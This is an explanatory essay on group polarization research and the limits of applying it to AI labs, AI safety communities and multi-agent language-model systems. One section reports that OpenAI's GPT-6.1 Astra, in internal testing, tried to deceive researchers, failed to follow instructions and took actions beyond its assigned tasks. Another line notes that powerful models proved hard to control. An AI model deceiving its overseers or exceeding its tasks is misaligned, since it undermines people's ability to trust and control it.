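# Limits of applying group polarization findings to AI communities and AI agents

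## What group polarization is and what produces it

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. For example, people who mildly favor a proposal will, on average, favor it more strongly after discussing it among themselves. Social psychologists have studied the effect since the 1960s. People now also use it to explain strong views in artificial intelligence labs and the AI safety field, and to predict the behavior of AI agents, which are language models that each have a role and a task and exchange messages. How well the findings support either use depends on what the experiments measured and what caused the groups' views to shift.

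In this literature, "extreme" means only further along the experimenter's chosen scale, in the direction the group already leaned (Sunstein, 2000). A group that moves from lukewarm to enthusiastic support for a sensible policy has polarized, and so has one that moves from suspicion to hatred.

### Conformity, groupthink and opposed camps

Conformity moves people toward the views of others, but a pull toward the group's average cannot explain polarization, which moves the group past its starting average. In Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiment, people who judged the movement of a point of light in each other's company settled on middling estimates, a result that Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* contrasts with the polarization findings. Solomon Asch later had people match the length of a line after hearing several of his confederates give an obviously wrong answer. By Sunstein's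 account, subjects erred 36.8% of the time under this pressure, compared with less than 1% in ordinary circumstances. These subjects adopted the confederates' answer and did not go beyond it.

Groupthink, the subject of a 1972 book by the psychologist Irving Janis, is a fault in how a group decides, in which members put harmony ahead of criticism and dissenters keep quiet. A group can have this fault without its average view moving, and it can polarize after an open and careful debate. Both Janis and Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, favor mixed groups, but Janis reached that advice without discussing polarization.

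The third confusion comes from the name. In politics, "polarization" usually means a population splitting into two hostile camps, but here it means the views within one group shifting in one direction, usually with less disagreement than before. This can make two camps move further apart if the members of each talk only among themselves. David Myers and George Bishop showed this in 1970 with high school students, whom they sorted into relatively prejudiced and relatively unprejudiced groups. After each group discussed racial questions separately, the gap between the prejudiced and unprejudiced groups was wider.

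### From the risky shift to group polarization

Research on group polarization began with Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals, using choice dilemmas, questionnaire items in which respondents give the lowest odds of success at which a fictional person should take a risk.

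One item concerns Mr. A, an electrical engineer with a wife and child. He has a job for life at a large electronics corporation, with a modest salary and a good pension. A small new company offers him a job with higher pay and a possible share in the ownership, but nobody knows whether the company will survive. Respondents imagine advising Mr. A and tick the lowest chance of the company proving financially sound at which he should take the new job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. They can also tick a box saying he should refuse whatever the odds, which is scored as 10.

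A lower number means more willingness to take risks. Suppose five people privately answer 3, 3, 3, 5 and 7, for an average of 4.2. They discuss the case, then privately answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5, for an average of 3.4. The group has shifted 0.8 points toward risk. If the members had simply converged, they would all have ended up near 4.2. If the experimenter also asks for one joint answer and they settle on 3, that answer is 1.2 points below their starting average. Sunstein distinguishes these two measurements. The difference between the joint decision and the starting average is a "choice shift". It depends partly on the decision rule, since requiring unanimity can let the most stubborn members determine the result. Group polarization in the strict sense is the change in the members' own views. The two usually occur together, though either can occur alone.

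Stoner's subjects were male graduate students of industrial management. Twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward risk, and so did the members' private opinions. Other researchers soon repeated the result with women, with people of other ages and occupations, and in about a dozen countries, and the "risky shift" became an accepted fact about groups.

The risky shift did not hold as a general rule. Certain dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, among them whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Myers wrote one about a young father with no savings who considers selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock, and groups that discussed it grew more averse to the gamble. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the effect in attitudes unrelated to risk. They had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom the students liked, and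 Americans, whom they did not, and both attitudes grew stronger. Moscovici and Zavalloni named the phenomenon group polarization, which made the risky shift and the cautious shift two cases of it. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) refers to more than 200 studies that support group polarization when all members start out on the same side.

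### Why the initial lean sets the direction

In Stoner's own data, the largest risky shifts were on items where people already leaned well toward risk before discussion, while items that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. So the direction of the shift goes with the initial lean, meaning the side of neutral on which the average view lies before discussion, and the size of the shift goes with the strength of that lean.

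Hong (1978) found that Taiwanese subjects moved toward caution on many of the same dilemmas on which American subjects moved toward risk. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) attributes the difference to the groups' initial medians, which were on the cautious side for the Taiwanese and the risky side for the Americans. If talking in a group or the wording of the dilemmas made people bold, both groups should have moved the same way.

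Two national samples differ in much besides their starting medians, and the other cross-cultural evidence is less clear. *Cultural Values and the Risky Shift*, a comparison of Ugandan and American students, found that the Ugandans were more cautious as individuals and that discussion produced no shift among them in either direction. Even the Americans moved less than earlier reports had suggested. Later studies of Chinese students have also tended to find no risky shift, while South Korean students show one reliably, so a broad label like "East Asian culture" predicts little. The better support for the rule is that the same population moves toward risk on some items and toward caution on others, depending on where it started. Predicting which way a new group will move therefore requires finding out where its members stand on that particular question, rather than assuming that groups take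 more risks.

### Argument pools

A group's initial lean predicts the direction of the shift but doesn't explain why discussion moves anyone. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed one explanation in the 1970s. It starts from the argument pool, which is all the arguments on a question that the members know between them. Each member knows only some of these and forms a view from that sample. In discussion, members share the arguments they know. Since they lean the same way, most of these arguments favor that side, and each member hears new reasons for the view they already held.

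Suppose three people are weighing a proposal. Each counts the arguments they know for it, subtracts those against, and takes the difference as their position. Each knows two arguments for and one against, so each starts at +1. No two of them know the same argument, so together they know nine, six for and three against. Once they have shared their arguments, each knows all nine and moves to +3. Nobody has reasoned badly or tried to please anyone. If all three had known the same three arguments from the start, they would have learned nothing new from the discussion and stayed at +1.

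The example assumes that members add arguments up. The ratio of arguments for and against is two to one both before and after discussion, so members who judged by the proportion would not move. Real groups shift more easily because people are more likely to voice arguments that favor their own side. If each of the three members keeps their one counterargument to themselves, each ends up knowing six arguments for and one against and stands at +5. The proportion of arguments in favor has then risen as well.

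Experiments support this explanation fairly directly. People still shifted when Burnstein and Vinokur gave them new arguments without telling them where anyone else stood. Bishop and Myers found in 1974 that the number of arguments and the side they favored predicted the size of a group's shift well. In this process, called informational influence, people move because they take what others offer as evidence. This need not be irrational, and Glaeser and Sunstein derive the same movement from a model of ideal learners.

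### Social comparison

The rival explanation concerns how members want to look. On many questions a group values one direction over the other, and people like to think of themselves as slightly ahead of the average in that direction. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote in 1974 that virtue lies in being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". Members can't know which position would put them ahead until the others have shown theirs.

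People also tend to misjudge what others think. One of Myers's dilemmas concerns Helen, who makes a living writing cheap westerns and is considering writing a serious novel. A typical respondent tells her to go ahead if the chance of success is 4 in 10, and supposes that most other people would want 5 or 6 in 10. When the group compares answers, the respondent learns that the others are just as bold, and some bolder. To be bolder than the others, the respondent has to accept 3 in 10. Everyone else makes the same adjustment, so the average moves. Comparison produces polarization because members want to be slightly beyond the average, whereas a member who only wanted to fit in would have stopped there. This is normative influence, in which people change their positions to win approval or avoid rejection.

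To test the idea, researchers showed people the positions of others without the arguments. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt did this in 1967 and found a substantial risky shift, about half the size of the one that discussion produces. Later experiments repeated the result with attitudes. Sunstein argues that this evidence for social comparison has a gap, because a position is also information. Someone who learns that four sensible people would advise Helen to write the novel at 3 in 10 may conclude that 3 in 10 is about right, without thinking about how they look to others. A shift after mere exposure therefore shows that arguments are not necessary, but it does not establish that people shift because they care how they look.

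### How much each explains

The two schools argued through the 1970s. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron held that people shift their views because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* is a reply from the other school, which held that arguments alone adequately explain the shift.

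Groups split into two opposed halves provide a better test because the theories predict different outcomes for them. If members compare themselves mainly with their own side, each half should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If arguments cause the shift, each half should hear reasons it had not considered and the gap should close. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the halves moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also appeared in the data but was small compared with this effect. The convergence was weaker on popular topics, as one would expect if both halves already knew most of the arguments. However, an experiment by Cason and Mui on giving up money for the sake of fairness supported social influence and found no support for persuasive arguments.

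Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis largely settled the dispute. Isenberg pooled the results from the two camps and concluded that both processes are real and usually occur together, and that either can produce polarization without the other. The question then became when each one dominates. Informational influence is stronger on questions with a factual answer (such as whether a defendant is guilty), in groups that care about being correct, and when members answer in private. Normative influence is stronger on matters of judgment (such as how long the sentence should be), in groups that care about harmony, and when members answer in front of one another.

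Self-categorization theory explains polarization as conformity to the members' idea of a typical group member. That idea can be more extreme than the group's actual average when the group defines itself against outsiders. A 1990 experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson supported this explanation, but a later experiment with choice dilemmas found that telling groups where an opposing group stood made no difference.

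Brauer and colleagues found that repeatedly stating a view makes the speaker's own position more extreme. They put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues and had them meet in pairs, with thirty seconds each to state a view. A fixed schedule kept how often a student spoke on an issue almost unrelated to how often that student heard about it. The effect of speaking was larger in groups whose members picked up each other's arguments. A second study confirmed this by telling some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid using them.

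Predicting polarization in an AI lab, a community or a set of AI agents requires three conditions. The decision has to resemble those used in the experiments. The members have to lean the same way before they discuss it, since opposed halves tend to converge and a group near neutral has little tendency to move either way. Finally, some members have to hear arguments that are new to them, or members have to want to compare well with the others. Among people, repetition might produce the shift without either of these causes. Whether it could do so in a language model is an empirical question, as is whether a language model has anything like a wish to look good.

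## How far the experiments resemble decisions in AI labs and communities

A person answering a choice dilemma advises a fictional engineer and is not affected by the result. People deciding whether to release an AI model may have built it, and their pay and reputation depend partly on what the model does next.

| Feature | Choice dilemma experiment | Release decision at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
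| Stakes | None for the participants | Revenue, careers and possible harm to the public |
| Expertise | Students reading an unfamiliar story | Specialists judging a system they built or tested |
| Hierarchy | Participants of equal standing | Staff advise and executives decide |
| Standard | Each person's own sense of acceptable odds | Often a written threshold |
| Evidence | The same before and after discussion | New test results can arrive at any point |
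| Meetings | One short session | Many, among people who know each other |
| Outside critics | None | Outside testers, regulators, journalists |

Written thresholds probably weaken polarization. If a company has promised not to release any model that fails a certain test, its staff only have to decide whether the model failed. But the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic publish also require judgment about questions such as whether safeguards are sufficient. Discussion could make a group's reading of such a rule more lenient if its members already lean toward release, or stricter if they lean toward caution.

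Hierarchy could reduce or increase the effect of group polarization on decisions. When an executive decides, the average view of the staff may not matter much. But staff who know what the executive wants have a career incentive to favor it slightly more than their colleagues do, which is a form of social comparison.

Established groups tend to polarize less than new ones, and so do groups discussing problems they know well. Argument pools would explain this, since colleagues who have debated AI risk for years have already heard most of each other's arguments, although a new model gives them new ones to discuss.

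Real stakes don't reliably produce polarization. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The researchers expected like-minded groups to become more extreme, but discussion moderated their choices, even in groups of selfish participants. The moderation disappeared when people went back to deciding alone. An AI lab's release committee could likewise reach a moderate decision without changing what its members privately think.

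### Citizens, jurors and judges

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Small groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Disagreement within the groups shrank, and the gap between the two cities' views grew.

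The experiment used real political opinions, which are closer to views on AI policy than opinions about a stranger's job offer are. It also measured opinions before and after the discussion, which most field studies do not do. But the groups were temporary, and their conclusions were not binding on anyone.

Mock juries, like release committees, apply a standard to evidence. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied how mock juries set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a defendant. According to Glaeser and Sunstein's summary, juries that began with strong outrage at the defendant became more outraged, and those that began with little became less outraged. The dollar awards often matched or exceeded the highest figure any juror had favored beforehand. Dollar awards have no upper limit, but a committee deciding whether to release a model or hold it back has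 only two options and cannot choose anything more extreme. The jury results therefore apply better to open-ended questions, such as how many months of extra testing to require.

Federal appellate judges resemble a company's reviewers more closely. They are experts who apply written rules, work together for years and make decisions with consequences. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 published decisions by three-judge panels, mostly on controversial subjects, and used the appointing president's party as a stand-in for each judge's ideology. Panels of three Republican appointees ruled in the liberal direction 34% of the time, compared with 61% for panels of three Democratic appointees.

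A gap like that could exist even if judges ignored each other, so individual judges' votes are better evidence of whether they influence one another. Courts assign judges to panels at random. The following figures cover the subjects on which the two parties' appointees differed.

| Colleagues on the panel | Liberal votes by Democratic appointees | Liberal votes by Republican appointees |
|---|---|---|
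| Two Republican appointees | 45% | 30% |
| One of each | 51% | 35% |
| Two Democratic appointees | 63% | 44% |

Judges of both parties were more likely to vote the way their side typically votes when they sat only with judges from their own party. Sunstein and colleagues think group polarization is a likely reason, mainly because like-minded judges raise fewer counterarguments. They note that a panel's composition makes a difference even though lawyers argue both sides before every panel. If they are right, a balanced briefing would not be enough to stop a like-minded release committee at an AI lab from polarizing.

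However, the data only allow comparisons between panels and don't include what any judge thought before conferring. The same pattern could arise if a lone judge goes along with the other two because a dissent takes work and rarely changes the result. A lone judge may also restrain the other two by threatening to expose a ruling that departs from the law. In cases on abortion and the death penalty, judges voted their convictions regardless of who else was on the panel. People who have held firm views on AI risk for a decade may be just as hard for colleagues to influence.

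A much larger study, *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2025), analyzed about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020. It found that a panel's political makeup was associated with outcomes in types of case that together make up about 90% of the total. The association therefore extends well beyond the most controversial subjects, but the study shares the main limitation, because it does not show that discussion made anyone's views more extreme.

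### Discussions that did not polarize

Much of the argument about AI takes place in writing, over days or weeks, between people in different places. Taylor and MacDonald, in *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* (2002), studied groups whose members discussed by e-mail for two weeks. They varied how identifiable members were and how strongly members identified with the group. Social identity theory holds that people take on the norms of groups they see themselves as belonging to. The results did not support its predictions about how polarization would differ between the conditions.

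This is a reason not to assume that every online community polarizes, but it is one failed prediction from one theory. In the same year, Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues found more polarization online than in face-to-face meetings when participants could not see or identify each other. They attributed the difference partly to participants raising more new arguments.

More evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a broad sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials and talks in mixed groups with a moderator. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on one that brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Participants' policy views moved closer together across party lines, and hostility between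 the parties fell. Across 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 group-issue pairs, polarization was neither routine nor strong.

Mixed groups have no strong common lean, so these results fit the theory. Like-minded groups are a harder test. In one experiment, researchers sorted people by their attitude toward a linguistic minority and had them talk with others who shared it. Only the groups that talked freely, without deliberative norms, polarized. In another experiment, opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they deliberated only with each other. How a company runs its meetings may therefore affect polarization as much as who attends them.

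### Isolation and costly dissent

AI companies discuss unreleased models in secret, which should make polarization more likely because most outside critics can't contribute arguments until the decision has been made. Sunstein (2009) argues that when a group separates itself from outsiders, its members can discredit what outsiders know and think, and nothing interrupts the group's movement toward an extreme. Keeping a model secret isolates employees less than that, since they still read the news and talk to people elsewhere. But nearly everyone who has the facts needed to judge whether the model is safe works for the company.

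Dissent can also be riskier in a company than in an experiment. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. An employee who expects to lose influence by objecting may withhold a counterargument, which makes the discussion more one-sided.

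A group's average rating can move a long way when only a few people give in. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed a number of experiments and concluded that shifts occur mainly in groups that start with a majority on one side and a minority on the other, as the minority moves across. Suppose eight people rate a release at +2 and two rate it at −2, on a scale where positive numbers favor release. Their average is +1.2. If the two dissenters move to +2, the average rises to +2 without anyone in the majority changing their mind. If the two only pretend to agree, a show of hands will look the same as if they had been persuaded, but their private ratings will not have changed.

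Pressure to agree can favor delaying a model as well as releasing it. In a safety team where most people want to hold the model back, the person who thinks it is ready has the awkward opinion.

### Different leans and selective membership

The AI community includes product teams eager to release, safety researchers who want more testing, academics who consider talk of extinction a distraction, and activists who want development to stop. People sometimes overlook these differences and predict that the community will polarize as if it had one opinion. If each group talks mainly among its own members, the theory predicts that the product teams will become bolder and the safety researchers more cautious.

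The direction in which a group leans also depends on the question. Employees of an AI company may believe both that AI could kill everyone and that their company should build it. Discussion could strengthen both beliefs, making the group more worried about AI on one measure and more committed to building it on another.

Strong agreement within such a group may result entirely from who joins and who leaves, rather than from discussion. People who consider AI dangerous are more likely to apply for safety jobs, and people who stop believing this are more likely to leave. Suppose ten people rate their concern about AI from −5 to +5 and average +2. If three members at 0 resign and three newcomers at +4 replace them, the average rises to +3.2 without anyone changing their mind.

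Separating the effects of selection and discussion requires following the same people over time, starting before they join. Random assignment also helps, as it does with judges, but nobody assigns people to AI companies at random. The two can also reinforce each other, because selective hiring creates the common lean that discussion then strengthens.

### What researchers have measured in AI communities

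The most relevant measurements come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about long-term risks. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Participants forecast alone and then worked in teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations. The two groups' forecasts converged little over months of discussion. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

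The tournament is now a record of what participants thought before AI progressed rapidly. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration among 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. As one would expect of a deliberately mixed group, it did not polarize, but the two sides hardly converged either, possibly because each had already heard the other's main arguments. Differences in training may also have contributed,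 since the skeptics were mostly superforecasters and the concerned participants were all experts.

Surveys show how widely views differ, but not how discussion affects them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

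Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Many people in the wider field therefore haven't heard arguments that safety researchers take for granted, though those arguments might not persuade them.

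The AI safety field comes closer to a like-minded group. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Forums can spread arguments, and career advice can select people who already agree, so both causes could operate in this community. However, the paper examines the field's institutions and practices and does not track how members' opinions change through discussion. None of these studies collected private ratings from a company's staff or a safety group before and after they talked.

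### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The experiments lack elements of real release decisions, such as one OpenAI made in 2026. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* account that, in internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

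People who read those test results alone might have reached the same decision, so it need not have been a cautious shift, in which worried staff talked to each other and grew more worried. The initial lean is also unclear from the commercial setting. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, which suggests it was inclined to release. If the people deciding did lean that way, polarization would have pushed them toward launching GPT-6.1 Astra as well. An observer who infers the initial lean from the outcome can make the theory fit either decision.

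The same problem affects a November 2026 Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Discussion among colleagues may have shifted opinion at the two companies, but employees at both had also seen powerful models prove hard to control in tests. A reader can't tell how much each cause contributed without knowing how many people held this view earlier, or what they thought before discussing it.

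A company could separate the effect of test results from the effect of discussion by asking reviewers for private ratings three times: before the test results, after reading them alone, and after the meeting. Suppose the scale runs from −5 for immediate release to +5 for holding the model back, and the average starts at 0. If the three averages are 0, +3 and +3, the test results explain the change. If they are 0, +1 and +3, and no new results arrived between the last two ratings, the group already leaned toward holding the model back and moved further that way after meeting. The company would need to keep each person's ratings as well as the averages, because deliberation can rearrange opinions in ways that standard polarization measures miss, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) argues.

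## When moving toward an extreme is sound reasoning

A company that finds its reviewers became more cautious after meeting can't tell from that alone whether they reasoned badly. Suppose five reviewers start at even odds on whether a model is dangerous, and each runs a different test that raises their own estimate to 60%. If the tests are independent, the five results together justify an estimate of about 88%. If all five reviewers instead read the results of a single test, the right estimate is still 60%, and a group that moved to 88% would be overestimating the danger.

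### A model of ideal learners

Glaeser and Sunstein model a group trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the damages in a lawsuit. The members use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a starting belief with new evidence according to how reliable each is. Before seeing any evidence, everyone's best guess is zero, with precision P₀ (precision is one divided by the variance). Each member then receives a private signal with precision P₁, which equals the true value plus a random error.

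A member who has only their own signal should estimate:

signal × P₁ / (P₀ + P₁)

The signal might be wrong, so the member moves only part of the way from zero toward it. If I members honestly share independent signals, they should all arrive at:

sum of signals × P₁ / (P₀ + I × P₁)

This is the average individual estimate multiplied by I(P₀ + P₁) / (P₀ + I × P₁), which is greater than 1 in any group of two or more. The group's estimate is therefore further from zero than the average individual estimate, in the same direction.

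In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, P₀ is 4, P₁ is 1, and three people receive signals of 0, 1 and 2. Alone, they estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. After sharing their signals, all three estimate 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their initial estimates. Each person was right to be cautious with one unreliable signal, but three signals justify less caution. If more people joined and the signals still averaged 1, the estimate would approach 1 but not pass it.

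The model suits questions that have a true answer. It fits choice dilemmas less well, because the odds a person should require are not a matter of fact. Respondents could still learn something relevant from discussion, such as how hard it would be for Mr. A to find another job.

### When a group should go further than its members

Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, extend this reasoning from estimates to decisions. They assume members are rational, want the same outcome and know more together than apart. They also assume the problem is "monotone", which roughly means that evidence pointing higher always calls for a higher choice. They give conditions under which a group's best choices vary more than its members' best individual choices, so groups choose extremes more often.

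*Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, an early draft by Sobel (2006), compares two tasks. In the first, people guess the number of balls in an urn. If everyone guesses between 100 and 300, a group guess outside that range would usually be surprising, though it could be right if members had each shaded their guesses toward a shared starting belief, as in Glaeser and Sunstein's example. In the second, people divide money between a safe investment and a risky one. Someone with one favorable report on the risky investment might sensibly put only a little into it. If several people learn that they have independent favorable reports, they can justify investing more than any of them would have alone. Unfavorable reports justify a shift toward safety in the same way, so rational groups can show both risky and cautious shifts.

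Sobel also proves that if members could hold any kind of information, almost any group decision could be rational, whatever the members recommended beforehand. So an outsider who knows only how people voted before and after a meeting can't tell whether they reasoned badly.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that real groups learn as much as these models assume. The Colorado groups polarized even though the public had already debated affirmative action and same-sex civil unions at length, and few participants could add new facts about climate change. Glaeser and Sunstein suggest that people are often "credulous Bayesians", who treat other people's opinions as independent and unbiased when those opinions are not. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer from the topics and the participants' backgrounds that the discussions contained little new information.

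To model shared sources, they let ν stand for the share of the signals' error variance that members have in common. The correct group estimate becomes:

sum of signals × P₁ / ((1 + ν(I − 1)) × P₀ + I × P₁)

Suppose three people all repeat one report with a signal of 1. Their errors are identical, so ν is 1 and the correct estimate is 3/15, or 0.2, the same estimate one person would reach from reading the report alone. Credulous Bayesians treat the repetitions as three separate reports, with ν equal to 0, and reach 3/7, or 0.43. If they recognized half of the overlap, they would reach 3/11, or 0.27.

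The following table extends this example to other group sizes. The last two columns show the average squared error the group believes the credulous estimate has, followed by its actual average squared error.

| People repeating the report | Correct estimate | Credulous estimate | Error they expect | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
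| 10 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Someone who had never seen the report and guessed zero would have an average squared error of 0.25. Three credulous people therefore do worse than someone who knows nothing, while believing that they do better. Glaeser and Sunstein prove more generally that if people are credulous enough and share enough of their error, larger groups are less accurate.

They also find that intellectual diversity helps credulous groups more than careful ones. Suppose four people repeat one report, with the same precisions as before. Their average squared error is 0.31 if they are credulous and 0.20 if they correct for the overlap. If two of them switch to a second, independent report, the error falls to 0.19 for the credulous group and 0.17 for the careful one. The second report gives both groups new evidence, but also makes the credulous group's assumption of independence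 less wrong.

Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2014), in *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, tested how people weigh each other's information when it is independent. Their 84 subjects chose how much of £10 to invest when conditions were equally likely to be good or bad. Each then privately drew a card that indicated the true conditions two times in three, and invested again. Next, they chatted in groups of three before making further choices. In 27 of the 28 groups, everyone truthfully told the others what they had drawn.

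One good card raises the probability of good conditions to 2/3, and three raise it to 8/9, so a group with three good cards has reason to be bolder. The most informative cases were the 34 people whose two partners reported opposite cards. Those reports cancel out, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to change the investment. Fourteen people kept theirs the same, five moved further in the direction of their own card, and fifteen moved against it. If people generally favored information that supported their own view, most of the changes should have been in the direction of their own card. The subjects were right to trust each other's reports, because each report came from a separate draw. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed if three people had reported the same draw.

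### Can a predictable shift be rational?

In the Bayesian model, an outsider who knows everyone's signals can predict which way the group will move, but members can't predict their own shifts. This is because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, a principle called conservation of expected evidence. A member who expects discussion to raise their estimate to 0.43 on average already has reason to hold that estimate. In practice, though, people often can predict their own shifts. For example, someone who joins an AI safety reading group may reasonably expect to become more worried about AI.

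In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that moving toward an extreme can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure what to make of it. In his main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make an English word. "P?A?ET" can ("planet"), and "P?G?ER" cannot. She gets a string that can be completed if a fair coin lands heads, and one that cannot if it lands tails. Suppose she finds a word for half of the strings that can be completed.

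On the standard account, Haley becomes certain of heads if she finds a word, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise lowers her estimate to 1/3. Her average estimate is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Dorst adds that strings containing a word tend to look more like words, and that Haley should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has noticed it. When there is a word and she misses it, her estimate should then be 2/3 instead of 1/3. This makes her more accurate, but it also raises her average estimate to 7/12, or about 0.58, an increase she can predict before she sees any letters.

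In Dorst's experiment, people who received solvable strings when the coin landed heads finished with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, compared with 36.3% for people who received them when it landed tails. The two groups diverged less when they saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. Dorst suggests that arguments work like the word searches, because it is often easier to recognize a good argument as good than a bad one as bad. Someone who hears many arguments for one side would then drift toward it even while judging each one sensibly. Looking for flaws reduces the drift, and someone who could find every flaw would not drift at all.

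*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. It argues that Haley either observes that a string looks like a word or does not. If she has beliefs about how often the string is a real word in each case, Bayes' rule determines what she should think, and the predictable increase disappears. On this view, any remaining drift is a sign that her beliefs are incomplete or that she miscalculated.

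A commenter adds that a gambler could profit from Haley. The gambler pays her 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. If she expects to value a $1 tails ticket at 48 cents on average after the search, the gambler also pays her 48 cents now for the right to receive one after the search. The two tickets together are sure to pay $1, so the gambler gains 2 cents. But Haley currently thinks a tails ticket is worth 50 cents, so she has no reason to accept 48. The objection about her beliefs is stronger. It depends on whether a rational person can always tell what they have observed, which Dorst denies.

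Dorst also accepts that a large, predictable shift over many steps is rational only under a looser standard, one that allows people to forget details of their evidence. He does not claim to have shown that real-life polarization is rational. If he is right, a predictable shift doesn't prove that a group's members made a mistake. But his argument doesn't justify counting one source several times.

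### People who read the same papers

Glaeser and Sunstein's formula also implies that a group of I people is equivalent to I / (1 + (I − 1)ν) independent people, where ν is the share of error variance they have in common. If that share is half, ten AI safety researchers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more researchers could never raise that number above 2.

AI safety researchers probably share much of their evidence, though the extent of the overlap is unknown. They read many of the same papers and forum posts, and the field attracts people who already find its arguments persuasive. If ten colleagues each mention the same alarming test result, the group has learned about only one test. The same applies to skeptics who rely on the same few rebuttals. The overlap is not complete, because two people who read the same paper may notice different flaws, and someone who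 repeats the experiment adds new evidence.

### Copies of one model

The overlap is easier to measure in AI models, because researchers can give them thousands of questions with known answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many independent votes a set of answers is worth. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight attempts by one model count as 2.6 votes. Telling the copies to use different reasoning strategies should have made their errors less alike, but it did not solve the problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers from the same model. Even at 0.53, an unlimited number of copies would count as fewer than two independent voters.

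Using different models makes errors less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be less independent in their errors, although they also make fewer of them.

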